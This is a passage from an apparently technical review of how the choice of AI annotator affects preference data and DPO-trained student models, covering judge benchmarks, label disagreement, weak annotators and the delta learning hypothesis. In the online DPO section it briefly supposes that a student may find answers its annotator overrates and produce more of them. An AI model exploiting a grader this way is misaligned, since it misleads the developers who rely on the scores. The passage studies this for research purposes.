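Price was a poor predictor of accuracy. GPT-oss 120B costs about a seventeenth as much per input token as GPT-5.4 but scored higher on JudgeBench. This comparison may not be entirely fair, because Norman and colleagues turned off reasoning in GPT-5.4 to make the models comparable but list no such setting for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7. Those two models normally reason before they answer, which could explain why they did so much better on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

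### Repeating a verdict and reversing the answers

An annotator can give the same verdict every time and still be responding to the answers' positions. Norman and colleagues gave 17 of the models the same pairs three to five times. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, with a score of 0.992 out of 1. But when the answers swapped places, it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Repeatability on its own is therefore weak evidence of quality, because the annotator in the invented example that picks by position would score 1.

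Across the 17 models, the average share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell from about 4% to 2%. Correctness may be easier for these two models to judge than preference.

Another common statistic, position bias, measures how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. It can be low even when many verdicts change with the order of the answers, because changes that favour the first position cancel those that favour the second. Kimi K2.5 had a position bias of only 0.004 on MT-Bench, yet it changed its verdict on 9.5% of pairs. For preference data, the share of changed verdicts is more useful because it counts the labels that depend on the order. A developer can find those pairs by running both orders, at twice the price, and then drop them or average the two verdicts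 as Lee and colleagues did.

### What an upgrade buys

Replacing an annotator with the next model up often brings a gain too small to detect. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) followed two upgrade paths a developer might take: the Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7.

Yang and colleagues compared each model with the next on three sets of answer pairs, which gave 18 tests. For each test, they took the pairs that only one of the two models got right and checked whether the split was more uneven than chance would explain. Among 18 tests, about one would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no upgrade had any effect, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

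The only improvement that held up was from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B, on two of the three datasets: LLMBar and a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead annotators, accuracy rose from 46.3%, which is worse than guessing, to 61.7%. No MiniMax upgrade changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points on any of the three datasets.

The other upgrades may still have helped. A test with 419 pairs can easily miss an improvement of a few points, and small improvements can add up. Qwen3 32B reached 67.8% on LLMBar, 6 points above the 4B model. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, it was slightly less accurate than the 1.7B model (76.9% against 77.9%).

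Switching to a different model family made a larger difference on LLMBar, where GLM-5.1 reached 90.0%. But MiniMax-M2.7 was the most accurate annotator on PandaLM, and mimo-v2-pro was the most accurate on the Arena sample.

How well a test can detect a better annotator also depends on how much people agree on the labels. Yang and colleagues compared the best model on PandaLM with a human annotator, using the other humans' labels as the standard. The model had a kappa of 0.753 and the human 0.920, so a better model could still have scored higher. On a set of graded answers to technical questions, the best model had a kappa of 0.620 and the human 0.562. When people agree this little, their labels can hardly be used to distinguish a very good annotator from a decent one.

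Taking several votes from the same annotator helped less than using a better annotator. With Qwen3-1.7B, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model made nearly the same errors each time. Juries of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors had been independent.

The two studies' results on length bias differ, apparently because they measured it differently. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict and found no correlation above 0.011. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers and measured a bias of about 0.13 in the MiniMax models and 0.547 in Qwen3-1.7B. An annotator whose verdicts don't correlate with length on ordinary answers may still be swayed by padding, which matters if some generators in the pool tend to pad.

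### Whose labels count as correct

Measuring an AI annotator by its agreement with humans assumes that it doesn't matter much which humans are used. Jha (2026) tested this assumption in *Whose Gold?* on MultiPref, a dataset from Miranda and colleagues with 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled every comparison. The two experts gave different labels about half the time, so many comparisons have no single expert label.

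Jha then kept only the 2,885 comparisons on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. Even then, the two groups gave different labels in 23.6% of cases and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. An annotator that perfectly reproduced the expert labels would therefore match the crowd labels on only 76% of these pairs. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the groups chose opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of cases, depending on how split votes are settled.

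MT-Bench has the same problem. Its creators and recruited experts labelled some of the same pairs. On 246 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

Jha found that experts and crowdworkers on MultiPref disagreed about as often when comparing closely matched models (48% of comparisons) as when comparing models far apart (51%). Label accuracy usually rises with the gap between two answers, so carelessness on near-ties should have led to more disagreement between closely matched models. The similar rates suggest that the two groups apply different standards, and that carelessness isn't the whole explanation. The evidence is limited, because the gap between two models is a poor guide to the gap between two particular answers, and many of these labels depended on how Jha settled split votes.

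A developer who wants a student that pleases ordinary users could reasonably prefer crowd labels, while one who wants reliable technical answers would probably prefer expert labels. The three open models that Jha tried as annotators all agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. This may be because the models' own preference training relied on crowd labels, but Jha did not test this.

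Jha also found that the output format mattered more than the choice of group. When one model had to return its verdict as a bare symbol instead of inside a structured data format, it repeated its earlier label on only 47% of 500 comparisons, even though the prompt and the temperature (the setting for randomness) stayed the same. An agreement figure therefore applies to a model with a particular output format, so a developer who changes the format should test the annotator again.

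### Ranking models and labelling pairs

Despite this disagreement, the expert and crowd labels ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order. As with the annotators that Han and Kim tested, disagreements on single pairs largely cancelled out in the totals. However, a student model trained on the pairs would still learn from every label that differed.

Experts and crowdworkers produced identical rankings partly by luck. Switching between them typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 points, and two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates a 28% chance that at least one of the six models would have changed place. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the chance rises to 86%, and with twenty a change is practically certain. Whether rankings are robust to label noise therefore depends on how many models are compared and how close their win rates are.

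### When even experts find it hard

Most of these benchmarks use questions that an ordinary reader or an automated check can settle, but developers increasingly want annotators for work that neither can assess. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models by asking which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety took part, and four of them graded each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements with a partner. The initial grades predicted other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, which made them almost useless as a standard. The grades given after discussion predicted those preferences 68% of the time, counting only judgments in which the researcher felt strongly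 confident. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals whose grades differed by at least two points and limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

Other researchers would agree with the labels on these pairs an estimated 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had graded both proposals in a pair, so the estimate combines grades from different people and is probably a little low. On the 50 pairs that allow a direct check, agreement was 83%.

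The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Still, strength on general agent benchmarks evidently didn't guarantee good judgment on this task. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on those benchmarks but performed near chance here.

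The researchers considered the gaps wide, so the pairs should have been relatively easy for any model that detected the same gaps. The models seem to have been judging something else. Baig and colleagues told both humans and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models still focused on this when both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs of this kind. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 reached 69%, much closer to the researchers. More reasoning also raised Fable 5's score, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, but did not reliably help the other models.

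The comparison with humans is uneven because the researchers who set the labels had discussed them with a colleague, while the models had no such opportunity. In the LessWrong comments on *TASTE*, a co-author agreed that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Without the discussion, the researchers agreed with each other at a rate close to chance. The labels also record which proposals researchers liked, and it is unknown whether those proposals would have led to better research.

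### What "a stronger annotator" can mean

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a stronger annotator than Qwen 3 8B by any reasonable standard. It came first or second on all three benchmarks that Norman and colleagues used, and it rarely changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. For models in the middle of the rankings, the measures conflict. DeepSeek V3.2 came third on MT-Bench and 13th on JudgeBench, while GPT-oss 120B came 12th on MT-Bench and sixth on JudgeBench. Which of them is stronger depends on whether the developer cares about preference or correctness.

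In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a useful way to think about such cases by separating which differences an annotator detects between two answers from how much weight it gives each one. They asked 21 models for an overall verdict on 50,013 pairs and for separate comparisons on 87 qualities such as clarity, specificity and correctness.

Even when two annotators chose different winners, they agreed about 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. In one example, 19 annotators compared two answers about exercising at home and split 8 to 11 on the winner. All 19 considered the same answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict considered the other more insightful, so they disagreed only about which quality mattered more.

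Cao and colleagues then left the annotators' comparisons unchanged and learned new weights from reference labels. Average agreement with reference labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 annotators improved. Much of an annotator's apparent weakness may therefore be a difference in priorities, which a developer can correct without using a larger model. On the datasets they tested, most of the gain came within the first 128 to 256 labels. But the method needs many model calls, since comparing a pair on 87 qualities in both orders takes 174 calls. A version with six qualities takes only 12 and still improved on the unadjusted verdicts.

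Changing the weights can't give an annotator an ability it lacks. When two annotators chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66% of the time. When they disagreed on either of these, at least one had misjudged the answers, and a more capable model is a more plausible remedy than new weights. Weights that work for one dataset also may not suit another. Longer answers tended to win in one of Cao and colleagues' collections and to lose in another.

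For preference data, "stronger" is most useful when it describes how accurately an annotator labels a particular kind of pair, as judged by the people the student is meant to serve. A developer can measure this directly by having those people label a few hundred pairs from the actual pool. With 400 pairs, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. That is precise enough to rule out a bad annotator, but often not to show whether the next model up is worth its price.

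## What changes in the student when only the annotator changes

Training a student on an annotator's labels tests the annotator more directly. If several annotators label the same answers and the rest of the training is identical, any difference between the students must come from the annotators or from chance.

### Five annotators for Tülu 3

While designing Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues had five models grade the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained a separate student on each model's labels. They tested every student on twelve benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), IFEval (instructions precise enough for a program to check whether they were followed) and AlpacaEval 2.

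| Annotator | Average of 12 | MMLU | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 64.8 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 64.8 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 64.6 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 64.4 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

The averages lie within 0.7 points of each other. Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o for its convenience, price and speed in large batches.

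Chance alone could produce a gap of this size. Melikidze and colleagues repeated one DPO run with five random seeds, and the student's average over four benchmarks varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Five repeats with the same seed varied by 0.4 points, because large training runs are not perfectly reproducible. Melikidze and colleagues disregard differences below 0.8 points. The Tülu 3 average covers the same four benchmarks and eight others, so that threshold doesn't apply exactly, but it suggests even the gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B could be noise.

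On the other hand, 0.7 points may be a large share of the gain from the labels. In a separate test of training settings, an early version of Tülu 3 scored 55.7 before preference training and at best 57.3 after training on UltraFeedback. If the students in the annotator test started from about the same level, GPT-4o's labels added 1.6 points and Llama 3.1 70B's added 0.9. Lambert and colleagues don't give the starting score for the annotator test, so this comparison is rough. But a total gain of less than two points leaves little room for the test to show which annotator's labels are better.

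The annotators may also have labelled different pairs. If Lambert and colleagues paired the answers by grade in this test, as in the full recipe, the annotator influenced which answers were paired as well as how they were labelled, although the answers themselves stayed the same.

### A small annotator trained for the task

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tried much smaller annotators. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers marked the more helpful or harmless of two answers, and split it in two. They trained an annotator on the human labels in one part and had it label the other. The annotator computed $\beta\,d(y)$, the quantity inside the DPO loss, for each answer and chose the answer with the higher value. They then trained a student on these labels.

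A separate reward model gave an average score of 4.84 to the answers of a student trained on labels from OPT-125M, an annotator with 125 million parameters, about a tenth of the student's size. A student trained on human labels for the same pairs scored 4.63. Over five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, a difference well within the variation between runs. For this student, it is safer to conclude that the small annotator matched the human labels than that it beat them. With Mistral-7B as the student, the annotator's labels had a larger lead over the human labels, 7.90 to 7.19.

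Tao and Li then trained the same student on labels from each of four annotators: OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4. The first three gave nearly equal results, and OPT-125M's labels produced a better student than GPT-4's did.

The comparison with GPT-4 changed both size and training, so it doesn't show that size is unimportant. The three smaller annotators were trained on thousands of human labels from the same dataset, while GPT-4 received only a prompt. A trained annotator learns what these particular crowdworkers rewarded, including their quirks, whereas GPT-4 had to apply a general idea of helpfulness and harmlessness. Cao and colleagues found that a few hundred reference labels can correct much of this kind of mismatch, so GPT-4 might have done better with such labels. Without training on these labels, OPT-125M would probably have done no better than chance.

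The three trained annotators allow a fairer comparison. Llama 3 8B is 64 times as large as OPT-125M, yet the students trained on their labels were about equally good. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) reports that label accuracy also rose only slightly with annotator size. Across four sizes of trained Qwen2.5 annotators, agreement with human labels rose from 62.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 65.7% at 7 billion. Noise in the human labels limits how high these figures can go, so they may understate the advantage of the larger models.

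### Which labels were wrong

OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. To investigate how such labels could train a good student, Tao and Li split the pairs by whether the two labels matched and compared the annotator's errors with random ones. In the table, the quality gap is the chosen answer's reward-model score minus the rejected answer's. The two gaps marked "about" are calculated from Tao and Li's other figures.

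| Labels | Agreement with humans | Average quality gap | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 1.52 | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M, all pairs | 60.6% | 1.23 | 4.84 |
| OPT-125M, agreed pairs only | 100% | 2.27 | 4.78 |
| OPT-125M, disputed pairs only | 0% | −0.36 | 4.01 |
| Human, 39.4% flipped at random | 60.6% | about 0.3 | 3.91 |
| Human, flipped pairs only | 0% | about −1.5 | 1.53 |

When the annotator disagreed with the human label, the answer it chose was on average only slightly worse than the human's choice, and in 44% of those pairs it scored higher. The annotator's labels therefore kept about 81% of the quality gap in the human labels, while random flips at the same rate kept only about 21%. Two sets of labels that match the human labels equally often can thus have very different effects on a student.

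The disputed pairs were also harder for GPT-4. Tao and Li asked it ten times about each of 100 disputed and 100 agreed pairs. It gave its more frequent answer 66% of the time on the disputed pairs and 84% of the time on the agreed ones (an even split would be 50%).

Students first went through ordinary training on the chosen answers, which is one reason the student trained only on disputed pairs still scored higher than the untrained model's 2.2. The same reward model supplied both the gaps and the student scores, so any bias it has affects both.

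The DPO loss helps to explain why students tolerate so many errors. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, and flipping a label reverses its effect. If an annotator is right with probability $p$ and its errors are random, the average push towards the better answer is proportional to

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

The share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones is 0.8 at 90% accuracy and 0.2 at 60%. As this difference shrinks, training favours the better answer less strongly, but it still does so as long as accuracy stays above 50%. Errors on near-ties do less damage than this calculation suggests, but systematic errors can do more, since an annotator that always favours long answers will teach the student to write them.

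### Using the annotator's confidence

An annotator that is unreliable on close pairs becomes more useful if it can identify them. Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B on 30% of the human labels to give each answer a score $s$. They defined the annotator's confidence in a label as

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A score difference of 0.2 gives a confidence of 0.10, a difference of 1 gives 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. If the scores are well calibrated, $\sigma(s_w - s_l)$ is the probability that the label is right, and $C$ equals the $2p-1$ above.

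A developer can use this number to filter pairs, keeping only those with the highest confidence, or to weight them. Weighting keeps every pair but multiplies its loss by $C$, so near-ties contribute almost nothing.

To test filtering, Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B on labels from OPT-125M, and Qwen2.5-7B on labels from Qwen2.5-0.5B. The results below show how often a reward model scored the student's answer to a prompt higher than the answer from the same model before preference training. They are averaged over the harmless part of HH-RLHF, the helpful part, and both together.

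| Labels used | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Most confident 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| All of the annotator's labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |

Discarding 70% of the pairs improved both students. Weighting also worked well, averaging 69.1% across two larger students, three training methods and three datasets, compared with 65.8% for human labels on the same pairs.

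Afzali and colleagues report that weighting works better than filtering, but that comparison looks unreliable. On the combined HH-RLHF data, the OPT-1.3B student trained on human labels scored 64.4% in the filtering experiment and 71.5% in the weighting experiment, so the set-ups evidently differed. Each main result also comes from a single training run.

The measure could also favour the small annotator. Each student first trained on the answers its own labels marked as chosen, so better labels may have raised the baseline that student was then compared with. A direct comparison between two Qwen2.5-7B students avoids this problem. In all four datasets, the student trained on confidence-weighted labels scored higher than the one trained on human labels on more than half the prompts.

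The comparison with human labels is weaker evidence about weak annotators than it seems, because only the AI labels were filtered by confidence. The annotator is confident mainly when it sees a large difference between the answers, so this filtering also selects pairs. A fairer test would compare human and AI labels on the same pairs, chosen for high AI confidence.

### Annotator scores and student scores

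Melikidze and colleagues compared four possible annotators on RewardBench 2 before choosing one for their pipeline. Three were general models that graded answers with the probability-weighted method, as Qwen3 235B later did in the pipeline. The fourth was a reward model trained specifically to score answers.

| Annotator | RewardBench 2 | Factuality | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.6% | 69.2% | 43.7% |
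| Qwen3 32B | 73.1% | 78.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 74.4% | 85.1% | 36.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 83.9% | 84.4% | 65.6% |

How the annotator turned its judgment into a grade mattered more than which of the three general models was used. When Qwen3 235B used its most probable grade, its score fell from 74.4% to 69.8%, a bigger drop than switching to Llama 3.3 70B would have caused. Its agreement with human choices on AlpacaEval fell from 62.7% to 60.4%. Asking it to reason first cut throughput from about 12,000 samples an hour to 800. When it reasoned and then wrote out a whole-number grade, over 20,000 of roughly 486,000 replies were in a format the researchers' program could not read.

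The small reward model had by far the best RewardBench 2 score, but in early experiments its labels made the students significantly worse, so Melikidze and colleagues used Qwen3 235B instead. They give no figures for the worse results and don't explain them. Perhaps the reward model has consistent biases that barely affect its benchmark score but add up over a whole training set. The choice of annotator clearly affected the students here, and choosing by RewardBench 2 score would have led to the wrong one.

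### Relabelling legal answers

Another approach is to have several models annotate the same answers and count how many training labels change. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, using answers to 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. Four generators answered each question from retrieved legal passages, which sometimes lacked the necessary evidence. GPT-OSS 120B then labelled 2,400 answers.

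A fixed rule turned these labels into pairs. It ranked declining to answer above answering when the evidence was missing, and below it when the evidence was present. If the evidence was present and both responses attempted an answer, the rule compared them on faithfulness to the passages, then correctness, then completeness, and the first difference decided the winner. Removing ties left 1,220 pairs.

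When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from the annotations of three other models, 91.7% kept the same winner and only 1.2% reversed. The rest presumably became ties. This is weak evidence that the choice of annotator hardly matters, because most of the pairs were very easy to label. In 957 of them, one answer attempted the question and the other declined, which almost any model can recognise, and 99.8% of these kept their winner. That implies that only about 62% of the remaining 263 pairs, where the annotators had to judge the content, kept theirs.

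Agreement on faithfulness was especially weak across the four annotators (kappa 0.38). Franzone and colleagues didn't retrain a student on the other models' labels, so the effect of these disagreements on the student is unknown. Changing the answers did have a large effect. Ministral 8B ranked 61.9% of test pairs correctly after training on the original legal pairs, and 81.8% after training on versions rewritten to have similar lengths. The test pairs had been rewritten in the same way, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

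### Why the differences may look small

The simplest explanation is that many pairs in these datasets have a wide gap in quality between the two answers. UltraFeedback's generators differ greatly in ability, so all five Tülu 3 annotators probably agreed on a large share of the labels. If two annotators agree on 90% of 10,000 pairs, only 1,000 labels differ. Even if the stronger annotator is right on 70% of those, it gets 400 more labels right than the weaker one, or 4% of the dataset. The size rule also depends on such gaps.

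Swapping one annotator for another can't reveal an error that all the annotators share. If all five overrate confident, well-formatted answers, all five students will learn to write them, and their scores will stay close together. Detecting the error requires an outside standard, such as verifiable answers or careful human judgment. A benchmark like AlpacaEval 2 may not provide one, because its own annotator could overrate the same answers.

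The averages in the Tülu 3 test were also an insensitive measure of the annotator's effect. Preference labels can't add much factual knowledge, and the students' MMLU scores differed by only half a point. The range was 2.2 points on IFEval and 2.9 on AlpacaEval 2, with Llama 3.1 70B's student last on both. If repeated runs vary by about 0.35 points, a researcher would need around four students per annotator to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.7 points in the average, and about 21 to detect a difference of 0.3 points.

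All five annotators may also have been good enough, and a much weaker one would have made the student noticeably worse. Tao and Li's results suggest that a weak annotator can be good enough when its errors fall on pairs of nearly equal quality. But some annotators must be too weak, since Qwen3 1.7B chose the worse answer more than half the time on LLMBar.

### When a better annotator clearly helped

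Changing the annotator has the largest effect when the training pairs come from the student's own answers. In online DPO, the student writes two new answers to each prompt, an annotator labels them, and the student updates before writing more. Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way with two annotators of about half a billion parameters each. One was their small annotator, trained on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs, and the other was a publicly available reward model.

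| Dataset | Small annotator | Dedicated reward model |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 55.1% | 85.3% |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 46.2% | 66.9% |

The gaps of 30 and 21 points are far larger than any in the tests on fixed answers. On TL;DR, the student with the weaker annotator fell below 50%, so it usually scored worse than before preference training. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the student's answers and those the small annotator had learned from, and a plot of the texts' numerical representations shows the two sets of answers in different regions. The student may also have found answers that the annotator overrated and then produced more of them, which can't happen with a fixed dataset.

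The annotator's training data also shifted the student toward the quality those data emphasized, even when the annotator's size and the answer pairs stayed the same. Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B annotators on different mixtures of harmlessness and helpfulness labels. Each annotator then labeled the same balanced set of answer pairs to train a Qwen2.5-7B student. When 80% of the annotator's training labels were for harmlessness, the student scored 61.6% on harmlessness and 60.5% on helpfulness. When 80% were for helpfulness, the student scored 56.1% on harmlessness and 67.1% on helpfulness.

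Deliberately corrupting the annotator's training labels had a similar effect. The researchers added examples in which a harmful answer was marked as better. As the share of these examples rose from 5% to 20%, the student's score on harmlessness prompts fell from 70.1% to 62.2% with Tao and Li's method. With confidence weighting, the score fell less, from 69.3% to 65.1%, but it still fell because an annotator can be confident about a preference it has learned wrongly.

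Even the format of the judgment made some difference. When Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to score answers separately, its students averaged 69.8% over HH-RLHF and TL;DR, compared with 66.9% when it learned to read both answers together. A length limit also removed more training pairs in the joint format, which may explain part of the gap.

These improvements came from using an annotator that suited the answers it had to judge, or one whose training labels matched what the student was meant to learn, and none of them required a larger annotator. On this evidence, it is hard to justify paying for the next larger model when a developer has a fixed dataset of mostly wide-gap pairs. The case for a better annotator is much stronger with online training, but the annotator has to be better at judging the answers the student is currently writing.

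## The quality gap as the training signal

If weak and strong annotators produce nearly the same student from pairs with a wide quality gap, a developer may be able to label those pairs without an annotator. Geng and colleagues go further with their delta learning hypothesis, which is that a student can learn from the difference between two answers even when it could already write a better answer than either.

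They define the utility of an answer as any measure of how good it is. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs in which the chosen answer has a higher utility than the rejected one and two conditions hold:

1. The chosen answer is no better than what the student can already produce, so training the student to imitate it does harm or at best doesn't help.
2. Preference training on the pair still lifts the student above the utility of the chosen answer.

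The first condition rules out the obvious explanation, that the student imitates better answers. Imitation here means supervised finetuning, which raises the probability of the chosen answers and ignores the rejected ones.

In a pilot experiment that suggested the idea, Geng and colleagues removed the strongest generators from UltraFeedback, so that every remaining answer came from a model ranked below Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised the average slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5, more than eight points above the result of imitation.

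### Three bold headings over two

For a cleaner test, the researchers defined utility as the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings on average when the prompt asked for bold sections. The researchers had the same model write answers with an exact number of headings and trained it on 16,384 examples.

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings the student then wrote |
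|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Both answers in the 3-over-2 pairs had fewer headings than the student normally wrote, yet the student's heading count rose to 81.1. Reversing the pairs cut the count to 1.1, and pairs without a gap left it almost unchanged. The increase therefore came from the direction of the gap and not from preference training in general.

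Nobody would want 81 headings. In one published example, the student put nearly every word in bold. The pairs showed that more headings were better, but none showed that an answer could have too many. The lack of an upper limit is harmless for a quality like correctness, but it could be a problem for traits that are good only in moderation, such as length or caution.

A second controlled test used ordinary answers. Llama 3.1 8B was trained to prefer its own answers to 50,000 prompts over those of Llama 3.2 3B, so the chosen answers were exactly at the student's level. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with reversed labels lowered it to 63.2. Both changes fit the hypothesis, but 0.4 points is about one standard deviation of the run-to-run variation that Melikidze and colleagues measured, so this test is weak evidence by itself.

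### Replacing the Tülu 3 data

The large-scale test started from Tülu 3 8B before preference training and used the prompts from the Tülu 3 recipe. The size rule labeled every answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and every answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected. Generating the data took about 6% of the computation used for the original data. GPT-4o graded the answers only for comparison, and the chosen ones averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the chosen answers in the Tülu 3 data.

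| Preference data | Average score of the chosen answers' generator | Student's average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | Several, mostly much stronger models | 63.0 |

The lead of 0.4 points over the Tülu 3 data means little, especially since Geng and colleagues report the best of five random seeds, though Lambert and colleagues also picked their best seed. It is still remarkable that the two are level. The same Qwen pair also matched the original preference data for OLMo 2 7B, with an average of 55.0 against 54.8.

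However, the averages make the chosen answers look weaker than they were. Qwen 2.5 3B has about the same average as the untrained student because it is far better at some tasks and far worse at others. It scores 63.1 on MATH, where the student scored 31.2, but only 31.5 on DROP, a test of reasoning about a passage, where the student scored 61.2. It beats the untrained student on seven of the eleven benchmarks, and those seven account for about 85% of the student's total gain. On these tasks, the student may have improved partly by copying better answers.

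Some individual results do fit the hypothesis. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 64.0 on IFEval, and training on its answers raised the student's score from 71.3 to 78.6. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7 on GSM8K, and the student's score rose from 76.0 to 81.5 after learning to prefer Llama's answers.

In a later study with a stricter set-up, *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only on pairs from models that performed worse than it did. The best pair of generators raised its average score on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 4.7 points. On questions that require searching for information, the best pair added 3.0 points, although the training method for these also included some imitation of the chosen answers. Training Qwen3-8B only to imitate Qwen3-4B's search answers made it worse. These results support the hypothesis better than the Tülu 3 comparison does,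 because Qwen3-8B had less to copy.

The gap also has to be positive for the quality that the developer cares about, and a larger model isn't better at everything. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests) than Qwen 2.5 1.5B. After training on that pair, the student's average resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after training on the Tülu 3 data. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student learned from this negative gap. That can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 3.2 1B, and the student trained on that pair still fell to 82.0. The researchers think the prompts, which all these datasets share, caused part of the decline.

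### Twenty-one pairs of generators

To find out how wide the gap must be, the researchers used seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. For each of the 21 possible pairs of models, they built a dataset from the same 100,000 prompts, always labeling the larger model's answer as chosen, and trained a separate student on it. GPT-4o graded 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the gap as the difference between the mean grades of the chosen and rejected answers.

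The student's average rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, beyond which nearly all the datasets worked about equally well. The Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, although many models and an annotator had produced them. Both the Tülu 3 data and the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B have gaps above that level, which would explain why the students trained on them performed so similarly.

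Three of the datasets fit this pattern less well. The one with chosen answers from the 1.5B model and rejected answers from the 0.5B model improved the student less than its quality gap would predict, perhaps because the 1.5B model was the only model much weaker than the student that wrote chosen answers. The other two made the student worse than it was before training. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32B or the 14B model wrote the rejected ones.

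The DPO loss allows this kind of damage because it depends only on the difference between the two values of $d$. In the earlier example, the chosen answer doubled in probability, the rejected one halved, and the loss fell to 0.626. The loss would fall to the same value if the chosen answer halved in probability and the rejected one dropped to an eighth. Geng and colleagues saw both probabilities fall on the two harmful datasets. They conjecture that both answers were much better than the student's own, so training made good answers less likely. They leave open what, besides its size, makes a gap useful.

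They also grouped the datasets by the model that wrote the chosen answers and took the best student from each group. Students improved as the chosen generator went from 1.5B to 3B, roughly the student's own level, but not by much after that. This comparison favoured the large generators, since the 72B model could be paired with six other models and so had six chances at a good result, while the 1.5B model had one. Students trained by imitation kept improving as the generator grew, but imitating even the 72B model's answers helped less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model.

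The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the gap from the effect of each answer's quality, because within one family of models, a wide gap nearly always means a strong chosen answer, a weak rejected answer, or both.

### Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o

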